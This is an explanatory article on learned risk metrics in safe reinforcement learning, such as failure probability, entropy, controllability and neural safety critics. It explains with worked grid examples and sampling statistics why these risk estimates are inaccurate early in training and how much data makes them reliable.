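# Learned risk metrics in safe reinforcement learning and why they are inaccurate early in training

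## What is a learned risk metric, and how does an agent use it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Errors are harmless in a video game, but on a physical machine they can crash a helicopter or make a tank overflow. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints, during learning, after deployment or both.

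A risk metric is any number attached to a state or action that is meant to express how dangerous it is. In some safe reinforcement learning methods, the agent learns this metric from experience, alongside reward, instead of relying on engineers to write the dangers down beforehand. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) argues that hand-written safety rules cannot scale to messy, open-ended environments, whereas a program can easily recognise a failure once it has happened, such as a robot falling over or a hand dropping an object. The agent can use these labelled failures to learn to predict failures before they happen, but it first needs to experience some itself or have a record of someone else's.

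### A robot, a grid and a pit

A robot might move around a floor of square tiles, where one tile holds a charging station and another is a pit. It can move up, down, left or right, but the floor is slippery, so it sometimes slides onto the wrong neighbouring tile.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the tiles), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r$ for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from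 state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

The robot does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate $Q$ from the moves it makes. After each one it computes the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

which is the gap between what it had expected and what it now expects after seeing one more step. It then shifts the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\delta$. The correction leans on $Q(s',a')$, itself only an estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

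The pit is an unsafe state, which means it counts as a failure. It is also an absorbing state, which means the robot can never leave it, whatever it does. The charging station may also be absorbing, if the task ends there, so an absorbing state is not necessarily unsafe. In nearly all experiments, a failure ends the episode and someone puts the robot back on a starting tile, which is called a reset.

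To state that the robot should reach the charger and also stay out of the pit, researchers commonly use a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost $c$ for each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) and *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) both set the cost to 1 for a step into an unsafe state and to 0 otherwise. Since entering an unsafe state ends the episode, the undiscounted expected total cost equals the probability of entering one.

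### Failure probability

That equality is the idea behind the oldest of the four metrics described here. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2005, define the risk of a state as the chance of ever entering the set $\Phi$ of unsafe states when the agent follows policy $\pi$:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{P}\big(\exists i:\; s_i \in \Phi \mid s_0 = s\big).$$

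They then introduce a cost signal $\bar r$ that equals 1 exactly once in an episode that ends in failure and never in any other episode. The undiscounted sum of these costs is either 1 or 0, and the expectation of such a variable is the probability that it equals 1. Risk therefore has the form of a value function, and the agent can learn it with the machinery it already uses for reward. The update for a state-action pair is

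$$\bar Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(\bar r + \bar Q(s',a^*)\big),$$

where $a^*$ is the action the agent currently prefers in the next state.

Suppose the robot's shortest route to the charger crosses two tiles beside the pit, A and then B, and that each move along this edge has a 10% chance of ending in the pit and otherwise succeeds. The true risk is 0.10 at B and $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.19$ at A. A robot that learns with $\alpha = 0.5$ starts with a risk estimate of 1 for the pit and 0 for every other tile. Its first fall from B raises the estimate for B to 0.5. The estimate for A stays at 0 until the robot next crosses from A to B, and then rises to 0.25. The true risk also depends on the policy. A robot that steps back from the edge whenever it reaches A has a lower failure probability there.

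Most earlier work measured risk by the variability of the return, but Geibel and Wysotzki explain why that doesn't work here. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If it falls with probability $\rho$ and otherwise reaches the charger, the variance of its return is $\rho(1-\rho)$, which is 0.0475 whether it falls 5% or 95% of the time. The worst possible outcome doesn't distinguish between policies either, because any route on a slippery floor can end in the pit. Geibel and Wysotzki showed the problem with variance on a six-by-six grid with eleven unsafe tiles along two edges, one goal close to them, another in the far corner, and moves that went astray with probability 0.21. A policy that headed for the unsafe tiles as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

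They found the same thing in a more practical task, in which a controller had to keep a tank's outflow near a target rate while keeping the tank level within its permitted range. They tried a published learning method, by Neuneier and Mihatsch, with a parameter that shifts behaviour from risk-seeking to risk-averse, where risk means the variability of the return. Changing the parameter made no difference. The method always learned to hold the outflow at its target regardless of the tank level, because that policy earns the best possible return every time and so has no variance.

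### Entropy and expected reward

Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at McGill University, starts from a different intuition: an action is risky if its outcome is uncertain or if its outcome is bad. Her measure is a weighted sum of the two,

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = \lambda\, H(s,a) - (1-\lambda)\,\tilde R(s,a).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the next state, which measures how unpredictable it is and is zero when only one outcome is possible. $\tilde R$ is the expected immediate reward of the action, normalised against the other actions available in the same state. García and Fernández call this the "normalized expected return", but Law uses only the reward of the next step. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between $H$ and $\tilde R$. Both terms depend on transition probabilities, so the agent must have a model of the environment or build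 one by counting the transitions it observes.

Law deliberately made the measure local so that the agent would weigh immediate danger at each step without distorting its long-term values. As a result, a pit two tiles away does not raise the risk score. The entropy term can also give a harmless step the same score as a dangerous one. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and entropy is measured in bits. A step that leads with certainty into the pit, with a normalised reward of −1, has zero entropy and scores 0.5. A slide onto either of two safe tiles, with equal chances and no reward, has one bit of entropy and also scores 0.5.

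### Controllability

Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, avoid the need for a model. They reason that an agent wishing to stay safe should seek out states where it can predict the effects of its actions, and they read predictability off the temporal-difference errors, which the agent computes anyway. Their controllability is the negative of the mean absolute error:

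$$C^\pi(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\delta_t| \;\big|\; s_t=s,\, a_t=a\,\big], \qquad C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta_t| + C(s,a)\big).$$

Controllability is at most zero, and higher values indicate greater safety. It uses the absolute error rather than the variance because outliers affect the absolute error less, and errors measured against a value function that is still changing contain many outliers.

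One test of the idea used a grid of 18 by 18 tiles with slippery patches. An ordinary move gave a reward of −1, while a move off a slippery tile gave a random reward between −12 and 10. That range also averages −1, so the patches were noisier than the rest of the floor but no worse on average. The controllability metric identified the patches correctly, and agents that used it learned faster and with less spread between runs. This shows that controllability detects noise, but whether noise is dangerous depends on the task. If a robot falls every time it steps off a ledge, its value estimates soon predict the fall perfectly, the errors shrink to zero, and the ledge is rated highly controllable. Only the ordinary reward estimate can then keep the robot away.

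### The safety critic

The modern form of the failure probability is the safety critic, a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates the chance of failure for an action in a state. With $\mathcal{I}(s)$ equal to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, Srinivasan and colleagues define it through a Bellman equation, an equation that ties the value of one state to the values of its successors:

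$$Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

If the robot is already in the pit, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the discounted average of the next step's values, taken over the places where the robot may land and the actions that $\pi$ may choose there. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on recorded transitions. A delayed copy of the network computes the right-hand side. Srinivasan and colleagues do most of this training on a practice task before the real one. Unlike a table, the network can estimate the value for a tile the robot has never visited by generalising from similar tiles.

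The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ limits how far back from a failure the signal travels, but it also makes the value understate the probability of later failures. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, a failure that is certain to occur in ten steps gets a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Geibel and Wysotzki noted this underestimate and suggested that an agent could learn with the discounted version while using the undiscounted one to check its limit. Someone who sets a threshold on a discounted critic as if it were a plain probability will allow actions that risk failure many steps later.

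### From a number to a decision

The mildest use of a risk metric is as an exploration bonus, an amount added to an action's estimated value when the agent decides what to try. Gehring and Precup let the agent pick the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \omega C(s,a)$, where $C$ is controllability and $\omega$ sets its weight. Law combines risk and value into $p\,(1-\text{Risk}) + (1-p)\,Q$ and makes actions with a higher total more likely without ruling any out. She noticed that the safety term can be positive even for a risky action, so it can raise the totals of bad actions as well as good ones and make the agent pick the bad ones too often. A bonus therefore influences which actions the agent tries but doesn't guarantee that it avoids risky ones. In a small maze-like task, Gehring and Precup found that a moderate weight on controllability sped up learning, but a very heavy weight slowed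 it because the agent no longer explored enough.

A safety filter is stricter. It checks each proposed action against a risk threshold $\varepsilon$ and removes those above it. In the version of Srinivasan and colleagues the filtered policy is

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the robot at the edge of the pit, a filter with a threshold of 0.15 and an accurate, undiscounted critic would block the move along the edge from A (risk 0.19) and allow the one from B (0.10). If the critic were untrained and output zero everywhere, the filter would let the robot step into the pit.

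Zhang and Guo also use a threshold, but to stop the episode early instead of swapping the action. Their risk estimate comes from a classifier that compares state-action pairs from trajectories that ended badly with pairs from all trajectories, rather than pairs known to be safe, because nobody can certify that a given pair will never lead to harm. If predicted risk rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a 100-step path to failure, a threshold of 0.5 stops the agent after 50 steps. A higher threshold lets the agent explore longer but leads to more accidents.

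An agent can also use the metric in its objective, as a penalty or a constraint. Zhang and Guo subtract predicted risk from reward, so the agent maximises the sum of $r - \lambda\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid s,a)$. Geibel and Wysotzki maximise $\xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi$, starting from $\xi = 0$, where only risk matters, and raising $\xi$ until the risk of some state passes the permitted limit. On their six-by-six grid, the limit was 0.13. The safest policy kept the risk of every tile outside the unsafe set within that limit and had a mean value of 0.442, while the policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit on two tiles. The safest policy's mean value was therefore only slightly lower, though it sent the robot from one central tile to the more distant goal.

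Penalties are hard to set by hand. Van Havermaet and colleagues illustrate this with three routes across a small grid, all of which satisfy the same safety constraint. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is 0, the riskiest route scores best. If it is −100, the longest detour scores best. The route they consider right scores best only at −10, and the designer must already know which route is right to choose that value. They therefore remove the reward for failure from the objective and rely on the constraint to limit risk.

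Finally, a metric can trigger a backup policy that steers the agent somewhere safer when the estimated risk is too high. This also gives the agent something to do when every action exceeds the filter's threshold and the filter's formula yields no action. Srinivasan and colleagues describe two precursors. One was a plant controller with a learned safety function and a backup policy for leaving critical states. The other was a robot that started a "reset policy" when a learned value fell below a limit. García and Fernández propose handing control to a teacher in the same way. They write the condition as controllability at or above a threshold, but under Gehring and Precup's definition this would call the teacher in the most predictable states, so the inequality must be reversed.

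### The diagnosis of 2015

Each of these uses depends on a roughly accurate risk value. García and Fernández made this their main criticism of "risk-directed exploration", the family in which they place Law's measure and controllability. These methods learn the risk values during training, so they protect the agent only once it has approximated those values correctly. García and Fernández write that it would be desirable to prevent risky situations "from the early steps in the learning process". Their comparison of all the families they surveyed is condensed below.

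| Family of methods | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise the worst case | Useful where rare, large losses are unacceptable | Too pessimistic; variance does not suit every domain; loses the true long-term value of actions; no detection of risk in the early steps |
| Build risk into the objective | Easy switch between cautious and bold behaviour; detects long-term risk | Can be too pessimistic; loses the true long-term value of actions; no detection of risk in the early steps |
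| Constrain the objective | Explores only where the constraints hold | Often computationally intractable; limits are hard to choose; constraints on return or its variance do not suit every domain |
| Supply initial knowledge | Guides the agent to relevant regions from the first steps | Bias towards suboptimal policies; later exploration can still reach catastrophe; hard to initialise complex structures |
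| Learn from demonstrations | Derives the policy offline, hence safely | Limited by the quality of the demonstrations; no guidance in states they do not cover |
| Take a teacher's advice | Keeps the agent from catastrophe from the first steps | An agent that asks for help notices only short-term risk; a teacher who decides when to step in relies on intuition and must watch constantly |
| Direct exploration by risk | Detects long-term risk | No detection of risk in the early steps |

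The same drawback appears in three rows, and in all three the agent typically has to learn what is dangerous from its own data. The row on constraints should probably list it too, because an agent that must estimate the cost of its actions from samples is in the same position. "Long-term risk" is also a loose fit for the last row. The term describes the failure probability well, and García and Fernández themselves suggest using that function to direct exploration, but Law's measure covers only the next step.

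The same two researchers had explained this earlier for the failure probability in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), which first appeared in a journal in 2012. They point out that with temporal-difference learning, the agent must visit unsafe states repeatedly, through car collisions, helicopter crashes or company bankruptcies, before it can approximate the risk and start to avoid them.

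This historical statement of the problem concerns methods from 2005 to 2013, most of which used tables or simple function approximators, and it predates the neural safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues. García and Fernández described the problem but did not measure how wrong the early values are or how long "early" lasts. Van Havermaet and colleagues repeated in 2021 that the metric is often wrong in the early steps, and Zhang and Guo accepted in 2022 that an agent in an unknown environment will inevitably meet unsafe states at first.

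## Why are the estimates wrong at the start of training?

Before training begins, a risk estimate has not been checked against the environment. If the estimates are stored in a table, the programmer sets their initial values, usually to zero, and if a neural network produces them, they depend on its random initial weights. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) train several cost networks that differ only in their initial weights on the same data. They use the spread of the networks' outputs to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of data. The outputs disagree where data are scarce, so much of each estimate there still comes from the random initial weights.

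A safety filter uses these estimates from the first step. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter that draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and picks the one with the lowest failure probability, as estimated by a learned critic, even if that estimate is above the risk threshold. The threshold depends on the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes, and the algorithm's initial settings make it zero for the first batch. As written, the algorithm doesn't update the critic until the first batch ends, so the critic's random starting weights determine which actions count as safest throughout that batch.

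### Before the first failure

Real experience doesn't help correct the estimates until it includes a failure. Until then, every recorded step has a failure label of 0, so the training target for each estimate is just the discounted estimate of the next state. A critic that starts at zero everywhere stays at zero, while one that starts at 0.5 everywhere drifts downwards because each update multiplies the next state's estimate by the discount. With a discount of 0.9, twenty full sweeps over the records bring it down to about 0.06. If the robot is lucky enough to avoid failure at first, the estimates therefore end up low everywhere it has been, including the edge of the pit.

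Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that when the only safety signal is a binary flag for failure, an agent that learns purely online must fail a few times. An agent could still avoid failure by luck, but it would not have learned where the danger is. The argument also depends on the flag being binary. If the robot had a sensor for its distance from the pit, and the designer told it that small distances are bad, it would have a warning before any fall.

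### How slowly a warning travels back

The first failure corrects only part of the error because bootstrapping carries information about the failure back one state at a time. Suppose five one-way tiles lead to a pit. A robot that steps onto the first tile is certain to fall, so the true risk of all five is 1. Their estimates start at 0, and the pit's risk is fixed at 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discount, each update sets a tile's estimate to the average of its old estimate and the next tile's estimate. The robot updates the tiles in the order it visits them, so the first fall raises the last tile's estimate to 0.5 and leaves the other four at 0.

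On the first fall, only the estimate for tile 5, next to the pit, changes. The estimates for tiles 1 to 4 stay the same because the robot updates them while every estimate ahead of them is still 0.

| Falls so far | Tile 1 (entrance) | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 | Tile 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
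| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 0.109 | 0.344 | 0.656 | 0.891 | 0.984 |

After five falls, the estimate at the entrance is about 0.03. It doesn't pass a risk threshold of 0.1 until the sixth fall, or 0.5 until the tenth. The estimates deeper in the corridor improve much sooner, but they can't help the robot because all five tiles are irrecoverable states, where the robot has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. Its last chance to avoid failure is before it steps onto tile 1, where the estimate is slowest to improve.

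Several methods speed this up. If the robot waits until the episode ends and then updates the tiles in reverse order, the estimate at the entrance reaches 0.03 after one fall and 0.11 after two. The robot can also store the fall and train on it repeatedly, as most modern methods do. Fourteen forward passes over a single recorded fall raise the estimate at the entrance above 0.9. A neural safety critic with a delayed copy gains less from each pass, because the copy supplies the targets and the warning can't spread further back until the copy is refreshed.

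Another option is to label the whole path with its outcome instead of bootstrapping. All five tiles then have a target of 1, and the entrance reaches 0.5 after one fall. But if the robot crossed fifty harmless tiles before it entered the corridor, their estimates rise to 0.5 too, and come down only after later episodes pass through them safely. The robot still has to fall once before any of these estimates rise.

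### A target that moves with the policy

The failure probability of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the agent's behaviour keeps changing early in training. Suppose the floor is not slippery and the robot starts by picking its four moves at random. On a tile beside the pit, one move in four ends in the pit, so stepping onto that tile carries a risk of at least 0.25. A few hundred episodes later, the robot always turns away from the pit and the true risk is 0, but its records still include the old falls, so an estimate that counts them is too high.

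Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all the data since the start can overestimate risk, because even a cautious action appears unsafe if a reckless policy took over after it. They therefore train the critic on fresh episodes, which the agent collects with its filter switched on. This works once the critic is reasonably good, but at the very start the critic needs cautious episodes to become accurate, and the filter can't produce them without an accurate critic. Srinivasan and colleagues can accept this because they run this phase in a practice environment where failures are tolerable.

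Estimates based on old records can also be too low. A robot that always steps back from the edge at tile A generates records in which A is fairly safe. If it then discovers that the charger is further along the edge and keeps walking instead, the true risk at A rises to 0.19, which is higher than the old records suggest.

An update can replace the recorded next action with the one the current policy would choose, but the critic may have little or no data on that new action. This mismatch between the data and the current policy's behaviour is called distribution shift. It mainly affects off-policy methods, which learn from data that earlier policies collected. Wu and colleagues give it as a reason why cost estimates are worse in those methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit how far each update can change the policy, so that the new policy doesn't visit states too different from those the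 previous one visited.

### Rare failures and unvisited states

Even after several failures, unsafe examples are a tiny minority. Suppose the robot has recorded 10,000 steps, 5 of which ended in the pit. A critic that outputs 0 for all of them has a mean squared error of only 0.0005 on the failure labels. Networks usually train on small random batches, and with 256 steps in each, about 88% of the batches contain no fall. Some methods therefore store unsafe experience separately and sample it more often.

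Generalisation makes a network's risk estimates more accurate when an unvisited state resembles a known danger, but less accurate when a dangerous state resembles safe ones. If a robot has only ever fallen into the pit from the left, its network may give a low risk estimate for the tile on the right, because most tiles in that part of the floor are harmless.

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the agent has one policy for reaching goals and another, trained beforehand, that takes over when estimated danger is too high. The number of mistakes depended heavily on that earlier training. With one safety policy the agent made none in three runs, and with the worst it made more than 25. In a simulated task with a pole on a cart, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means the switch came too late. The paper takes this as a sign that the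 safety policy had little training on the states and actions involved. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of failures, but it is plausible, and it suggests that gaps in training can persist even after a good deal of it.

Ordinary exploration methods make this worse by sending the agent to the states where its estimates are least accurate. R-max, for example, assigns the highest possible value to every unknown state so that the agent will visit it. García and Fernández point out that R-max may be unsafe by itself for this reason.

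### How entropy and controllability mislead

The older metrics are also inaccurate early in training because of how they are defined. An agent that uses Law's measure without a ready-made model computes the entropy from the outcomes it has observed so far. An action tried once has only one observed outcome, with an estimated probability of 1, so its estimated entropy is zero.

In Law's test worlds, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped onto a neighbouring tile. If the slips divide equally between two neighbours, the true entropy is 0.92 bits. After five tries, there is a one-in-three chance that no slip has occurred and the entropy estimate is zero. The reward term in her measure doesn't correct this error. Falling off the cliff gave −1, reaching the goal gave +1 and every other step gave 0, so nothing lowers the expected reward of a dangerous move until the first fall.

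With both terms combined and $\lambda = 0.5$, an action that the agent has tried once without harm gets a risk of 0. A familiar action that sometimes slips but has never caused harm gets 0.46. This makes the metric incautious, because it favours the action the agent knows less about. Law's experiments used a version that looks two steps ahead, but when the agent learns its model, this version relies on the same sparse counts.

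Law also tested how this affects performance by running her method with the true transition probabilities and with a learned model. With the true model and a moderate weight on risk, agents scored higher from the start than agents that ignored risk. With the learned model, they needed twice as many trials to reach the same training score. Where the cliff lay close to the agent's route, they could learn a worse policy than agents that ignored risk. The results are averages over 20 runs on small grids, and they measure reward rather than the accuracy of the risk values. Still, the risk formula was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from having to learn the model.

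Gehring and Precup state that controllability is well defined if the policy is fixed and the value estimates are correct, but neither is true at the start of training. Early temporal-difference errors mostly consist of rewards that the agent has not yet learned to expect. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else, including falling into the pit, and all its estimates start at 0. Its first arrival at the charger produces an error of 1, and its first fall produces an error of 0. Controllability therefore drops for the step to the charger and stays at its maximum for the step into the pit. A large negative reward for the pit would lower controllability at the first fall, but an equally large positive reward would lower it just as much.

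Gehring and Precup reduce the problem by updating controllability more slowly than the values, at a tenth of the rate in their grid experiment, so that the values can settle first. But this makes early errors last longer. If the learning rate is 0.5 for the values and 0.05 for controllability, an early error in controllability takes about 14 visits to lose half its weight.

### Picking the lowest estimate

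Some early risk estimates are too high and others too low. An agent that looks for the lowest estimate tends to find the ones that are too low. If it chose its actions at random, these errors might roughly cancel out.

Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.1 and the agent has tried each of them five times. The chance that a given action shows no failures is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, so on average about six of the ten show none. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 should reject all ten actions, but it allows these six because their estimated risk is 0. Each observed failure rate is an unbiased estimate when taken alone, but the filter selects actions with low estimates, so the estimates for the allowed actions are biased downward.

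Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, state the general rule. If an estimate $\hat Q_C$ of future cost equals the true value $Q_C$ plus noise that averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\hat Q_C(s,a)\big] \;\le\; \min_{a} Q_C(s,a).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 and the left-hand side is practically 0. Bootstrapping then spreads this underestimate of risk, because the low minimum becomes the training target for the state before it. Bootstrapping is also slow to pass the high risk of the pit back to earlier states.

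Several measurements support this. Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with true ones, which they approximated by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. They tested CPO, which limits each policy update to keep the constraint satisfied, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost through feedback. Both of these widely used methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training in several environments. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on SAC-Lag, an off-policy method with a cost penalty, using 100 episodes per check. SAC-Lag severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the limit.

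Both groups propose a fix for the flaw they report. They measured total expected cost in simulation over the course of training, so their results don't isolate the early phase or a single catastrophic failure. But the effect grows with the noise in the estimates, and lack of data is one source of that noise, so there is good reason to expect it early in training. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still attribute constraint violations in off-policy methods to biased cost estimates and to exploration that ignores cost.

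Wu and colleagues explain why such errors matter more for cost than for reward. An agent can improve its policy with badly wrong reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly, but a cost estimate has to be compared with a fixed limit. The methods they study multiply cost by a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. If the limit is 0.10, the true cost is 0.12 and the estimate is 0.08, the weight falls when it should rise, and the next policy takes more risk.

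Bharadhwaj and colleagues' filter would be especially prone to this because it picks the lowest of up to 100 estimates. They counter it by training the critic to overestimate the failure probability.

### Why underestimates are corrected and overestimates persist

An agent that underestimates an action's risk takes the action and corrects the estimate from the results, but one that overestimates the risk avoids the action and gets no new data to correct the error.

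Suppose the robot can reach the charger by two routes, and its filter has a threshold of 0.15. Both risk estimates start at 0, and each crossing updates the route's estimate directly with the outcome, at a learning rate of 0.5. The first route has a true risk of 0.05, but the robot is unlucky and falls on its first try. The estimate jumps to 0.5 and the filter blocks the route, so the robot never makes the crossings that could correct the overestimate. The second route has a true risk of 0.5, but the first crossing goes well and the estimate stays at 0. The filter keeps allowing this route until a fall corrects the underestimate, which takes two more crossings on average. After that, the filter blocks both routes, although the first is ten times safer than the second.

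Statisticians have studied the same pattern in multi-armed bandits, problems where someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that a sampler that favours good results keeps trying options whose estimates start out too high, which brings those estimates back towards the true mean. It tries options whose estimates start out too low less often, so those estimates tend to stay too low. On average, the estimated rewards are therefore too low, which corresponds to estimated risks that are too high.

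*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) explains how this downward bias is compatible with the selection effect. The bias is downward for an option that the analyst fixed in advance, but it can be upward if the analyst picks the option because of its data, such as the one with the highest average at the end. In terms of risk, an agent can overestimate the danger of a typical action and still underestimate the danger of the action that looks safest. Bandits have no sequence of states, so these results apply to safety critics only by analogy.

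In a task with many states, bootstrapping adds a further asymmetry by spreading underestimates of cost back to earlier states more than overestimates. The training target for a state uses the action that the policy would take next, and the policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated cost. Gao and colleagues note that overestimates therefore spread only to a limited extent.

A network can correct its overestimate of an avoided action's risk by learning about similar actions, and an agent that uses a soft penalty instead of a strict filter will still try the action occasionally. But bad early experiences can have a lasting effect. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that severe penalties early in training lead agents to overestimate the risk of failure, which discourages further exploration.

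Law found that her learned models were least accurate when agents considered only risk or ignored it entirely. Agents that considered only risk seemed to revisit the same states and learn little about the rest, while agents that ignored it fell off the cliff in their environment so often that they gathered little data. She accepted that an agent that visits only the less risky states may form an inaccurate picture of its environment, and was willing to give up some performance to keep it safe. She also gave a counterexample in which a cliff separates the agent from its food, so a cautious agent stays on the safe side and eventually runs out of resources.

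## How much data makes a risk estimate reliable, and how can that be checked?

García and Fernández warned that learned risk values come too late for the early steps of training, but they didn't say how many steps count as early. Elementary statistics gives a lower limit on that number, and the limit depends mainly on how rare failure is. In each trial of one action in one state, the agent takes that action and then follows a fixed policy until the episode ends, either safely or in failure.

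### Ruling out a high risk

If the failure probability is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a risk of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, $n$ has to be so large that a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time if the risk really were $p$:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

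The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Ruling out a risk of 0.01 takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.001 takes 2,995.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons as a reminder that a series of operations without complications doesn't mean the risk is zero. The same applies to short robot experiments. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives upper limits on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. If the robot beside the pit has made a crossing 20 times without falling, the upper limit on its risk is just low enough to pass a filter with a threshold of 0.15.

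The formula also gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Medical researchers use it to choose sample sizes. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin* assumed that 6% of patients would react badly to the drugs and calculated a sample size of 48.4 patients.

If some trials end in failure, the agent needs more trials. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing so few failures would be only 5%. With one failure, ruling out a risk of 0.01 takes 473 trials, and with two it takes 628. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to certify trained policies whose internals the tester can't inspect. It avoids the more familiar normal approximation because that is unreliable when the risk is close to zero. For example, after a single trial without a failure, the normal approximation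 gives an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.

An upper limit on risk is higher than the best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends an explicit prior that includes what people already know. With little data, even priors meant to be neutral can give quite different estimates. After 50 trials without a failure, a prior that treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 1.0%.

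### Measuring the risk

It takes far more data to measure a risk than to rule out a high one. The usual estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, and its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As a fraction of the risk itself, this is

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That means about 10,000 trials if the risk is 0.01 and about 100,000 if it is 0.001. Rarer failures make the measurement slower, but the robot still has to fall about 100 times. A relative error of 20% requires only 25 falls, and one of 50% requires 4.

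A filter doesn't need this precision if the true risk is far from its threshold, but the amount of data required rises quickly as the risk gets closer to it. For success rates, *Physical AI* gives a comparable figure of about 356 independent trials of each policy to tell 60% from 70%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how many episodes it takes to find failures and estimate risk for trained agents in two simulations. One agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, while the other controlled a humanoid and failed if it fell over. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. That is more than the agent had used for training. Estimating the risk to within a factor of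 three, with 95% reliability, took 510,000 episodes for the humanoid and 11,000 for the car. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 never fell in the tests, so the tester had no basis for ranking those 36 against each other.

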